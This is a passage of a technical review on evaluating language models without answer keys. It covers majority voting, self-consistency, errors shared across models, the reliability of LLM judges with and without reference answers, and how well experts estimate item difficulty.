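| Purpose of citation, names only | 3 | 0.57 | 74.9% | 76.3% | 0.93 |

The vote never beat the best single model, but it came close, and a tester without labels wouldn't know which model was best. Agreement also gave a rough idea of the vote's accuracy. Agreement was clearly lower on the citation task, where the vote made the most mistakes.

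The news stories are the exception. The models agreed on them almost as much as on the film reviews, yet the majority vote was wrong more than twice as often. Agreement with the majority also didn't show which models were more accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate of the 11 but ranked tenth in agreement, while Grok 4.1 Fast ranked first in agreement and sixth in accuracy. Perhaps most of the models separated business from technology news differently than the people who labeled the stories, though the published scores aren't enough to confirm this. Difficulty doesn't explain the failure, because ranking the models by agreement worked well on the citation task, where they were less accurate.

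All five votes were right about three-quarters of the time or more, so these were easy tasks for this group of models. De-Marcos and colleagues recommend taking a vote only if alpha is above 0.6, and otherwise changing the prompt or the models. Their own results suggest that this rule is too simple, because the citation task with the shorter prompt fails the test even though its vote was right 75% of the time. Conversely, a group of models that all shared the same misconception would pass the test and vote for the wrong answer.

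### Deciding which answers to trust

Wrong majorities on single questions matter more when a tester uses agreement to decide which answers to accept.

Ding studied this use of self-consistency with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and the full model), all since overtaken by newer models. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. As a course assignment, 53 graduate students had the models answer each question 50 times, producing 265,000 answers to 394 questions. Ding then checked whether the most common answer was more likely to be right when a larger share of the 50 samples gave it.

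The rank correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. A model that repeated an answer more often was therefore more likely to be right, but none of the correlations was strong enough to make agreement a safe test of an individual answer.

Agreement was least useful for the full GPT-4.1. At least 80% of its samples agreed on 77% of its GPQA results, but accepting only those answers would have raised a tester's accuracy from 48% to just 52%. GPT-4.1 mini did better when the prompt asked it to reason step by step before answering. Its samples reached the same level of agreement on 59% of its results, and 72% of those answers were right. The full model was more consistent than mini but no more accurate. Ding suggests that the later stages of training may make a model concentrate on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right,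 but did not test this.

A smaller test with three of Anthropic's Claude models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent of the three, but its consistency correlated less strongly with its accuracy (0.44) than that of the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.74). The test had only 48 questions, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

Self-consistency was more useful for saving money. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once one answer is clearly ahead. It used 60% fewer samples on average without making more errors. If 20 samples already agree, another 30 are unlikely to change the answer, whether or not it is right.

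Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 with newer models and easier questions. They took 200 questions from each of four finance datasets and gave them to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, shuffling the options or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. This produced 23,170 observations, each with a consistency score from 0 to 1. They counted a score of 0.8 or more as high.

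Answers with high consistency were wrong about 6% of the time, compared with about 34% for the rest. But almost 90% of the answers had high consistency, so this group still contained 60% of all the errors, which a tester would miss by sending only the other answers to a human reviewer. In 77.7% of the consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant of the question. The share was 100% when the researchers shuffled the options, 69% when they paraphrased the question and, oddly, zero when they added irrelevant text (67 consistent errors).

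Zhang and colleagues argue that the problem doesn't depend on the threshold, since the share of observations that were both consistent and wrong hardly changed between thresholds of 0.6 and 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each score compares only four answers, the original and three variants. By their formula for multiple-choice questions, a three-to-one split scores about 0.59, so any threshold in that range lets through almost the same answers. The study is also smaller than its number of observations suggests. The observations come from 800 questions, and one question that a model persistently gets wrong can appear as an error many times.

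### When models share their errors

Asking several models instead of one should help if they make different mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 305 multiple-choice questions and 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this overlap is chance, since each question had only three wrong options, but it still limited the value of a vote. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

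Majority voting seems to have helped, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that it does not. The average model was right on about 75% of the questions, so the vote gained almost ten points over a model picked at random, and it beat 11 of the 15. Only someone who already knew which models were best would have done better without it. Still, if 15 models of this average ability had erred independently, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time, so most of the potential gain was lost.

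Other studies found the same overlap in errors between models from different companies. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,264 items. Both models were consistently wrong on 159 of them, while independent errors would have produced about 45 shared failures. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. The models' preferences for certain answer letters would predict about five such matches.

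Some of these shared errors may come from flawed questions. Ding mentions a GPQA item on which all four models compared chose D although the key gives B, and notes that a minority of the items seem ambiguous or mislabelled. The ten hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark include two that refer to a document the models never saw, one that is ambiguous, one that depends on contested legal doctrine, and one with an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". Failing these questions is weak evidence that a model doesn't know the law.

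Measuring shared errors normally requires labels, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a way to prove without labels that two models share some errors. The method pairs each claim with an opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", so that exactly one is true. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on how often the two models accept the same false claim.

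Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The tester can see these six contradictions and so knows that the models share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so the models don't both contradict themselves. If both reject it, their answers look exactly like confident, correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better lower bound is possible without labels or further assumptions, because swapping which claim is true in the remaining pairs would not change anything the tester observes.

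The study tested 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, it took pairs of claims from which two models accepted the same one, and measured how often that claim was false. The typical rate was below 3% on a dataset of simple factual statements. It was between 8% and 37% on three others, which covered reading comprehension, inference and film reviews, and the label-free bound could prove a rate of only 2% to 11% on them. A high bound is a useful warning that the models are often wrong, but a low one is not reassuring, because models that rarely contradict themselves can still be wrong together.

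### Is difficulty the cause?

These studies leave open whether agreement fails because a task is hard or for some other reason. Zhang and colleagues report that consistent errors become more common as questions become more complex. The table, based on their published counts, shows how often the models were wrong on each dataset and what share of those errors had high consistency, meaning a tester who relied on agreement would miss them.

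| Dataset | Type of answer | Error rate | Errors that agreement misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartered Financial Analyst exam, Level 1 | Multiple choice | 7.9% | 48% |
| Chartered Financial Analyst exam, Level 2 | Multiple choice | 8.9% | 58% |
| Chartered Market Technician exam | Multiple choice | 9.1% | 60% |
| FinQA, calculations from financial tables | Free-form number | 9.0% | 83% |

The share of missed errors rises from about half to more than four-fifths, but the error rate hardly changes. All four datasets were easy for the models. Level 2 of the analyst exam requires more steps than Level 1 but was only slightly harder for them. The table therefore shows that agreement can miss very different shares of the errors on tasks of nearly equal difficulty, but not what happens as a task gets harder. Because of this variation, Zhang and colleagues recommend labeling a small sample in each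 new field before relying on consistency.

Three groups of students tested GPT-4.1 mini on different selections of questions. In the table below, accuracy is the share of results in which the most common answer was right, and the correlation measures how well self-consistency predicted whether it was right. The largest jump coincides with a change in the type of answer. Ding's results also differ by type of answer, but in the opposite direction.

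| Model | GPQA accuracy | GPQA correlation | AIME accuracy | AIME correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 0.21 | 23% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 0.20 | 17% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, group 1 | 51% | 0.30 | 32% | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, group 2 | 52% | 0.26 | 36% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, group 3 | 52% | 0.35 | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, group 2, reasoning step by step | 58% | 0.38 | 44% | 0.58 |

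In every row, the models were less accurate on AIME than on GPQA, but their agreement tracked accuracy better. AIME was hard for all of the models, since the most common answer was usually wrong, yet agreement still helped to identify the questions they had got right. This is probably because wrong answers scatter more among AIME's thousand possible answers than among GPQA's four.

Answers to four-option questions can also agree because of where the options appear, regardless of the question. Ding took 48 GPQA questions and shuffled their options. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content across orders on only 35% of the questions, compared with 56% for the full model. Both models chose D less often than they should have, whichever answer was in that position. Shuffling the options between samples would expose this position bias, but it would not expose an error that leads a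 model to choose the same wrong answer in any position.

Free-form answers don't always scatter, though, as FinQA shows. A model that reads the wrong row of a table will calculate the same wrong number every time. If the answer key is wrong or rounds differently, a model that calculates correctly will also appear consistently wrong. The comparison with the exams isn't quite fair either, because FinQA questions have no options to shuffle and so went through fewer kinds of alteration. The number of different wrong answers the models actually give seems to be what matters, and the number of possible answers is only a rough guide to it.

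Difficulty does seem to matter when the type of answer is held fixed. Within each benchmark in Ding's table, the correlation tends to be higher where accuracy is higher, which matches what Yuan and colleagues found across the subjects of MATH. Neither result is conclusive. Ding's six rows cover only three models, have overlapping margins of error, and also differ in the model or the prompt. Yuan and colleagues held the models and the benchmark constant, but their subjects may differ in the kinds of mistakes models make as well as in difficulty. A cleaner experiment would ask the same questions with and without answer options, and vary the difficulty separately.

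The choice of models is another possible cause. Yuan and colleagues saw models from the same series overrate each other, so a panel from different companies might be safer. Earlier work cited by Gorbett and colleagues, including a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, found that errors overlap more within a model family. It also suggests that the overlap grows as models become more capable. If so, votes could become less useful for catching the remaining errors as models improve.

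Gorbett and colleagues show why mixing families helps less than one might hope. If two models wrongly accept shares p and q of the false claims, and c is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

pq + c√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Both models will accept 8.8% of the false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 lowers this to 7.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.3, reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.1%.

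To test this on real models, they trained simple classifiers to read a verdict on each claim from a model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared errors varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

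The Colombian results also suggest that how similarly two models answer depends more on their ability than on who made them. The strongest models gave similar answers whichever company had built them, and Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. This is partly because accurate models agree whenever they are both right, so it doesn't show that they share more of their mistakes. But a tester still can't assume that two models are independent just because different companies built them. Someone adding a second model to check the first would usually gain more by choosing an accurate one than one from another family.

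## How well can a model judge answers to questions it cannot solve?

A tester can also have a model judge mark each answer right or wrong. This could work on questions that are too hard for a vote among models, because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding one. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the "generator-verifier gap". But judges grade much worse on questions they can't answer themselves. Giving the judge a correct reference answer fixes most of the problem, but a tester without labels doesn't have one.

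### The threshold for a judge

A judge without a reference answer can solve the question itself and compare answers, or check the steps and claims in the answer it was given.

Suppose a judge wrongly treats 119 as prime. It will give full marks to any model that makes the same mistake, and it will mark "not prime" wrong if the answer includes nothing to check. If a model answers "119 is 7 times 17", the judge can do the multiplication and discover its mistake. A judge's reliability can therefore depend on whether answers include evidence it can check.

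A judge doesn't need to be right about most answers to rank models correctly. Let t be the share of right answers that it accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If a model has accuracy a, the judge accepts

ta + f(1 − a) = f + (t − f)a

of the model's answers. If t is greater than f, better models get higher marks. If t is smaller than f, the ranking reverses. A judge that accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones makes a mistake on most of the right answers, yet it ranks models correctly as long as t and f are the same for every model.

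### Grading without the answer key

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, ask how anyone could trust a student to grade an exam question that the student can't answer, without an answer key. To test this on language models, they collected 1,200 responses from six of them to 200 questions. Forty questions came from the maths and reasoning parts of MT-Bench, a popular conversational benchmark. The other 160 make up BFF-Bench, a new set of business and finance questions, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Each took about an hour to write. Three analysts with finance or related degrees graded each response, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% that had no clear verdict.

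Five of the models then acted as judges. The researchers measured the judges' agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) warns that raw agreement overstates how well judges can tell answers apart. For example, if the analysts mark 80% of answers wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with them 80% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

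The table shows kappa when judges graded one response at a time, split by whether each judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Solved, no reference | Solved, human reference | Not solved, no reference | Not solved, own reference | Not solved, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
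| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, agreement was low for every judge on the questions it had answered incorrectly. Yi was only slightly worse on these than on the others, but it judged both poorly. A human-written reference raised agreement on the unsolved questions to between 0.56 and 0.81. The estimates for these questions have margins of up to ±0.14, but the effect of the reference is much larger.

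The judges also compared pairs of responses in which exactly one was right. If the right response comes first half the time, a kappa of κ means the judge chose correctly in (1 + κ)/2 of the pairs. By this conversion, GPT-4o was right about 89% of the time on questions it could answer and 65% on the others. Phi-4's accuracy fell from about 84% to 46%, close to chance. The judges were therefore much worse at telling right from wrong on questions they couldn't answer, but they didn't consistently prefer the wrong response, as a majority vote can on a hard task.

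However, these averages include many wrong responses that differ from the judge's own mistake. A response that repeats that mistake should be much harder for the judge to catch. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models, especially when they had no human-written reference.

### What a reference can and cannot repair

A tester without an answer key might have the judge write its own reference answer before grading. When GPT-4o compared pairs of responses this way, kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer. On questions it had got wrong, kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16, probably because it was comparing both responses with its own wrong answer.

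MT-Bench came with reference answers written by GPT-4, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 they checked were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but the reference answer drops a minus sign, gets 0, and concludes that the three points lie on a line.

A wrong reference can do more harm than no reference. When Krumdick and colleagues gave judges a reference containing a mistake, the judges rejected many correct answers, but an unrelated reference did not have this effect. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) reports a similar experiment with judges that check the values AI agents enter into software tools. On two benchmarks, when the correct value in the reference was replaced with a wrong one, judges accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often.

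References written by GPT-4o worked about as well as human-written ones once people had confirmed that they were correct. When judging with good references, Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with the analysts more than GPT-4o did when judging with unchecked ones. A tester who has some expert time available may therefore do better to use it to check references than to find a stronger judge.

References help this much only if there is a single right answer. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested whether a small judge could tell if responses followed precise instructions, which many different responses can do. The judge was right 28% of the time with a reference and 50% of the time with a checklist of requirements instead.

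### Do newer judges solve the problem?

Krumdick and colleagues used models from 2024, and newer judges can answer many more questions. Early judges did very badly on JudgeBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is correct. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Anthropic's Opus chose the correct response in about 95% of the pairs, and 11 of 14 models built for quick decisions reached 90% to 93% when given a reference. So questions that earlier judges got wrong may now be easy to grade, and the 2025 figures are a poor guide to how well today's best judges would grade them.

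Newer judges still have trouble when a question is beyond them. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open-weight models on 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, such as what the median performance of a type of cell is across the published literature. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six systems, which all used Qwen3-14B but looked up information in different ways, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right.

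| Judge | What the judge had besides the question and answer | Kappa | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Correct answer | 0.98 | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Retrieved material | 0.58 | 66.8% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nothing | 0.56 | 69.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | Correct answer | 0.67 | 83.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Retrieved material | 0.23 | 59.1% | 30.1% |
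| Qwen3-14B | Nothing | 0.09 | 58.9% | 45.7% |

Without an answer key, Opus accepted a much larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. But most of the answers were wrong, so wrong ones still made up almost 40% of those it accepted. On questions that compared two materials or asked about trends over time, its verdicts were no better than chance.

Giving Opus the material the systems had retrieved made almost no difference. It was mostly up to eight passages of text, which can't establish a median across hundreds of papers. Supporting material can help much more on other tasks. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant source knowledge and 0.919 with a reference answer. A tester therefore has to check whether the material contains enough to settle the question.

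Overall scores can also hide a judge's mistakes. With the retrieved material, Opus put the systems' average accuracy at 20.8%, almost exactly the true figure. It rejected a third of the right answers and accepted 9% of the wrong ones, but these errors happened to cancel out.

### Are judges too generous?

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, studied the direction of judges' errors in three languages. They first tested what the judges knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to credit wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, which suggests that some verdicts had depended little on whether the answer was correct. On a smaller sample, the changes generally matched human judgments. They recommend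 comparing a judge's verdicts with and without references on a sample before using it without them.

Judges are also too lenient when they assess whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges wrongly accepted about three attempts for every one they wrongly rejected. The strongest judges were less lenient, but their ratio was still about two to one.

The solar cell study shows that a strong judge can be strict and still overestimate accuracy on a hard task. Without a reference, Opus rejected 31% of right answers and accepted only 11% of wrong ones. But it overestimated the systems' average accuracy, at 23.0%, because there were many more wrong answers than right ones.

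### When can a weak judge still rank models?

A judge's generosity does not harm a ranking if every model benefits equally. Vossler and colleagues worked out when judges' scores determine the correct order of the models, assuming unlimited questions and no labels. If answers are either right or wrong, one weak judge is enough, provided it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones and both rates are the same for every model. If judges treat only their own answers differently, two judges and four models are enough.

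A tester who doesn't know how often the judge errs can't work out the models' actual accuracies from the share of answers it accepts. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of model A's answers and 45% of model B's. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the models' accuracies are 50% and 25%. If it instead accepts 75% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, their accuracies are 75% and 50%. A is better in both cases, but the tester can't tell whether it is right half the time or three-quarters of the time. A few labeled answers would help the tester measure directly how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers.

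With three or more score levels, it can be impossible to tell from a judge's scores even which of two models is better. Suppose answers can be bad (1), passable (2) or excellent (3). A judge gives model A a 3 on every question, and gives model B a 3 on 60% of questions and a 1 on the rest. If the judge is accurate, A is better, with an average of 3.0 to B's 2.2. But perhaps the judge gives a 3 to any answer that is at least passable. Then A's answers could all be passable, for a true average of 2.0, while B's answers that received a 3 are all excellent, for a true average of 2.2. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help.

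Vossler and colleagues prove that this problem exists for any number of judges, though some models differ so much that their order is clear anyway. They suggest trying a range of assumptions about the judges and checking how much the ranking changes. For a tester with no labels, a right-or-wrong verdict may therefore be safer than a finer scale, if the task has right and wrong answers.

The result for two levels does not depend on how old or small the judge is, but real judges may not treat all models alike. In the solar cell study, Qwen3-14B accepted 59% of right answers and 46% of wrong ones, so on average it was above the threshold. Yet it accepted 68% of the wrong answers from the system that looked nothing up, and ranked that system first even though it was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of the system's wrong answers and also ranked it first. The system answered from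 Qwen3-14B's memory, and both judges also relied only on memory, which may be why they accepted so many of its mistakes.

Opus was also uneven, accepting 47% of wrong answers from the system that could query the database but only 6% to 11% from those that retrieved text. This raised the database system's apparent accuracy from 52.6% to 66.4%, but because that system was already the best, this had little effect on the ranking. The published rank correlations imply that Opus put two of the 15 pairs of systems in the wrong order, while Qwen3-14B got seven wrong, about as many as random guessing would.

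### Close and far pairs

Judges can also rank texts by comparing them two at a time, without giving any scores. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that the usual checks on such judges give too much weight to close pairs. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength θ and says that text i beats text j with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

If the strengths differ by 0.2, the better text wins about 55% of the time, so an occasional reversed verdict is only weak evidence that the judge has made a mistake. If they differ by 3, the better text should win about 95% of the time, and a reversed verdict is strong evidence of a mistake.

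Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs. Some made errors evenly across all pairs, while others made more of them on far pairs. The rankings became much worse as errors shifted to far pairs, even at the same agreement rate.

They then tested six small models, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, on 200 reading passages and 200 student essays. Each model compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. How often a model gave the same verdict both times on far pairs correlated strongly with the quality of its ranking (0.90). Consistency across all pairs had a weaker correlation (0.56), and with only 12 results, that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict on just 22% of the reading passage pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano, but their rankings were about equally good.

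A tester without labels can measure a judge's consistency but doesn't know which pairs of answers are far apart in quality. Brocai and Becker used human ratings to determine this. They also point out that the gaps between answers shrink when a set of questions produces uniformly weak answers. A task that is too hard for all the models being tested therefore leaves the judge with mostly close pairs. They acknowledge that the distinction between close and distant pairs probably matters less when questions have objective answers and the models clearly differ in ability, because few pairs are then close.

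### What is hard for judges but easy for people?

Human experience is an unreliable guide to which answers are hard for a model to judge. Cong and colleagues compared how eight people and 17 open-weight models rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. For each group, they fitted a statistical model that predicts every rating from the quality of the summary, the strictness of the rater and how hard it is to score well on that quality. They define residual hardness as the average distance between the actual and predicted ratings. If the statistical model predicts a 4 from each of three judges and they give 2, 4 and 5, residual hardness is 1.

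People and models agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a rank correlation of 0.37, but hardly at all about which ratings were hard to make (0.09). With only the three human experts and the seven largest models included, the correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for hardness stayed at 0.09. A model can therefore largely agree with experts about quality even if the cases it finds hard are different from theirs.

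Models and people differed most in judging consistency, meaning whether a summary agrees with the facts in the article. This was hard for the models in 75% of cases and for people in 51%, where "hard" means above the median difficulty for each group. Judging coherence was hard less often for the models (35%) than for people (57%). Simple features of the texts, such as their length and the number of digits and negations, partly predicted which cases were easy for people but hard for the models. A tester could use such features to decide which answers to send to a person.

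These models had at most 14 billion parameters, so frontier judges may struggle with different cases. Residual hardness also doesn't measure how often judges are wrong. A summary can look easy to judge because every judge misses an invented fact in it and gives the rating that the statistical model predicts.

Panels of judges have the same weakness. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) develops a label-free score to flag verdicts that a panel may have got wrong. The score combines how divided the judges are, how poorly each judge's confidence fits what the others' verdicts predict, and how much verdicts change when, for example, the answers are reordered. On questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, a panel of 17 judges was wrong 23% of the time overall, but only 6% of the time on the half that the score rated safest. On LLMBar, a test of how well judges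 assess instruction-following, the error rate fell only from 37% to 24%. The panels were right more often than not on all five benchmarks in the study, but the score can't show whether a panel is mostly right, because it measures departures from the judges' consensus.

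## How do experts decide that a task is hard, and how often are they right?

A panel of models can't show whether it is mostly right, so a tester might ask an expert how hard the questions are. Benchmark authors and exam boards do this routinely. Experts can often roughly rank questions by how hard people find them, but they are much worse at predicting how many people will answer each one correctly. Their labels are even less reliable for language models, which often fail on different questions than people do.

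### Tiers, grades and time

Many benchmark authors sort their questions into tiers such as easy, medium and hard, sometimes by counting reasoning steps. For the benchmark in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, a specialist in Indian financial regulation wrote 406 questions about official documents and labelled them this way. Easy questions require a single fact from the text, medium ones require combining several clauses or doing a calculation, and hard ones involve several regulations or complex arithmetic.

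Other papers use difficulty scales from education. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* sorts science questions by grade level, and separates high school questions from college ones in subjects such as physics. Professional exams also come in levels, though Zhang and colleagues found the second level of the analyst exam barely harder for their models than the first. Experts can also rate a question directly, for example from 1 to 3, or classify the kind of thinking it requires, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument.

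An expert can also judge difficulty by estimating how long a skilled person would need for a task, or a tester can time people doing it. But time measures the amount of work rather than the chance of a mistake, so it can miss the difficulty of a trick question that most people get wrong in five seconds.

### The Angoff method

To set a pass mark, an exam board needs to know how many candidates will answer each question correctly, as well as which questions are harder. Many boards use a method that Angoff described in 1971, in which panellists start from a shared idea of a minimally competent candidate, someone who knows just enough to pass. Each panellist then estimates, for every question, what percentage of such candidates would answer it correctly.

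As Ricker explains, each panellist's pass mark is the sum of their estimates, and the test's pass mark is the average of these sums across the panel. For example, a panellist who estimates 80%, 60% and 40% for three items expects a borderline candidate to get 1.8 items right. If the only other panellist's estimates add up to 2.2, the test's pass mark is 2.

Panellists may get to revise their estimates. *The influence of performance data on awarders' estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* describes this process for some multiple-choice vocational exams from the British exam board OCR. The panellists make their first estimates at home. They then meet to discuss the items, see what percentage of all candidates answered each one correctly, and revise their estimates. A tester without labels can't show panellists these percentages, because calculating them requires an answer key.

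The Angoff question is close to what label-free evaluation needs, because the expert estimates how many members of a specified group will answer correctly. A tester could ask an expert what percentage of ten particular models will answer a yes/no item correctly, and treat any estimate below 50% as a warning. The warning's usefulness depends on how accurate such estimates are.

### How well do experts predict students' results?

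*Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts* (Kolesnikova, Fedyanin et al., 2026) reviews studies that compared experts' estimates of difficulty with students' results. The correlations range from about zero to 0.9. Averaging several experts' estimates usually raises the correlation. In one study, individual judges' correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while the panel's average estimates had correlations between 0.80 and 0.87.

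*Comparing small-sample equating with Angoff judgement for linking cut-scores on two tests* (Bramley, 2020) treats a correlation of 0.6 between judged and actual difficulty as typical of published Angoff studies. If the correlation is r, predictions based on the experts' judgements have a typical error √(1 − r²) times as large as the error from guessing the average difficulty for every item. With r = 0.6, that factor is 0.8, so the judgements reduce the error by only a fifth.

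Teachers can be inaccurate even about their own students. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their 724 students would do on a 50-item science test. The teachers predicted the whole group's results better than those of borderline students, but weren't very accurate about either.

Correlations can also make experts look better or worse than they are. If a test mixes single-digit addition with calculus, almost anyone can put many of the items in the right order, and the correlation will be high. Benton therefore calculated how far predictions were from the percentage of available marks that students earned on each item (*How useful is comparative judgement of item difficulty for standard maintaining?*, 2020). The table shows some of his results, with errors in percentage points.

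| Test | How experts judged the items | Correlation | Error when guessing the average | Error when using the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school admission, arithmetic | Ranked all items | 0.84 | 25.1 | 13.7 |
| Year 7 reading | Angoff method | 0.80 | 25.3 | 15.4 |
| SAT mathematics | Ranked sets of seven | 0.79 | 28.2 | 18.9 |
| GCSE mathematics, best correlation | Compared pairs | 0.57 | 28.2 | 23.6 |
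| GCSE mathematics, worst correlation | Compared pairs | 0.26 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Road haulage qualification | Ranked small sets | 0.18 | 16.9 | 16.9 |

Experts' predictions correlated far more strongly with actual difficulty on the SAT questions than on the road haulage exam, but the SAT predictions were slightly further off. The typical error across the studies was close to 20 points.

An error of this size matters a lot near the threshold. Suppose the experts' judgements suggest that 60% of a group will answer a yes/no item correctly. If errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 20 percentage points, there is about a 31% chance that most of the group will get it wrong. For a prediction of 80%, the chance is about 7%. These figures overstate the experts' accuracy, because Benton converted their judgements into percentages using students' results, which a tester without labels wouldn't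 have.

Benton also found that, on most of the six GCSE mathematics papers he studied, the experts' judgements were about as informative as one student's results. Results from five students were almost always more informative than the experts' judgements.

Experts' errors only partly average out over a whole task. Benton split one exam paper into random halves 100 times, and in 28 of those splits, the half that experts considered harder did not have the lower average score. Random halves of the same paper tend to be similar in difficulty, so experts should do better with tasks that differ more.

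### When the expert doesn't know the answer

Angoff panellists typically see the correct answers, but experts who assess an unlabelled task don't have them. In *Is an Angoff Standard an Indication of Minimal Competence*, Verheggen, Muijtjens and colleagues had 13 trainee psychiatrists answer 120 psychiatry items without a key and estimate what percentage of minimally competent medical students would get each one right. Their estimates averaged about 55% for items they answered correctly and 45% for items they got wrong. Margolis, Clauser and colleagues (2015) also found that judges gave lower estimates for items they had missed.

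Experts may therefore have some sense that an item is difficult even when they get it wrong. But a ten-point difference is small compared with the typical error of such estimates, so it would reveal few of their mistakes. The difference also doesn't show that not knowing the answer changes an expert's estimate, because experts are more likely to miss harder items, which should get lower estimates anyway.

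Verheggen and colleagues suspect that experts who are given the answer to an item they couldn't have solved will reason backwards from it and underestimate the item's difficulty.

### Why comparing items is often easier

Experts also differ in how strict they are. On items they had answered correctly, one of Verheggen's judges gave average estimates of 27% and 22% for two sets, while another gave 69% and 74%. If these had been estimates for a group of evaluators answering yes/no questions, the first judge would have considered the task hard and the second easy.

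Asking judges which of two items is harder avoids this disagreement. If one judge estimates 30% and 20% for two items, and another estimates 75% and 65%, they still agree on the order. Comparison also removes a common bias. Bramley notes that experts tend to overestimate the difficulty of easy items and underestimate the difficulty of hard ones. This moves their estimates closer together, but the order can still be right.

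A panel usually compares many overlapping pairs or small sets of tasks, and a statistical method such as the Bradley–Terry model combines the judgments into one scale of difficulty. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014) report in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments* that earlier attempts to have experts rate items one at a time had mostly disappointing results. Their own judges ranked SAT mathematics items in sets of seven and did reasonably well, with little difference between judges.

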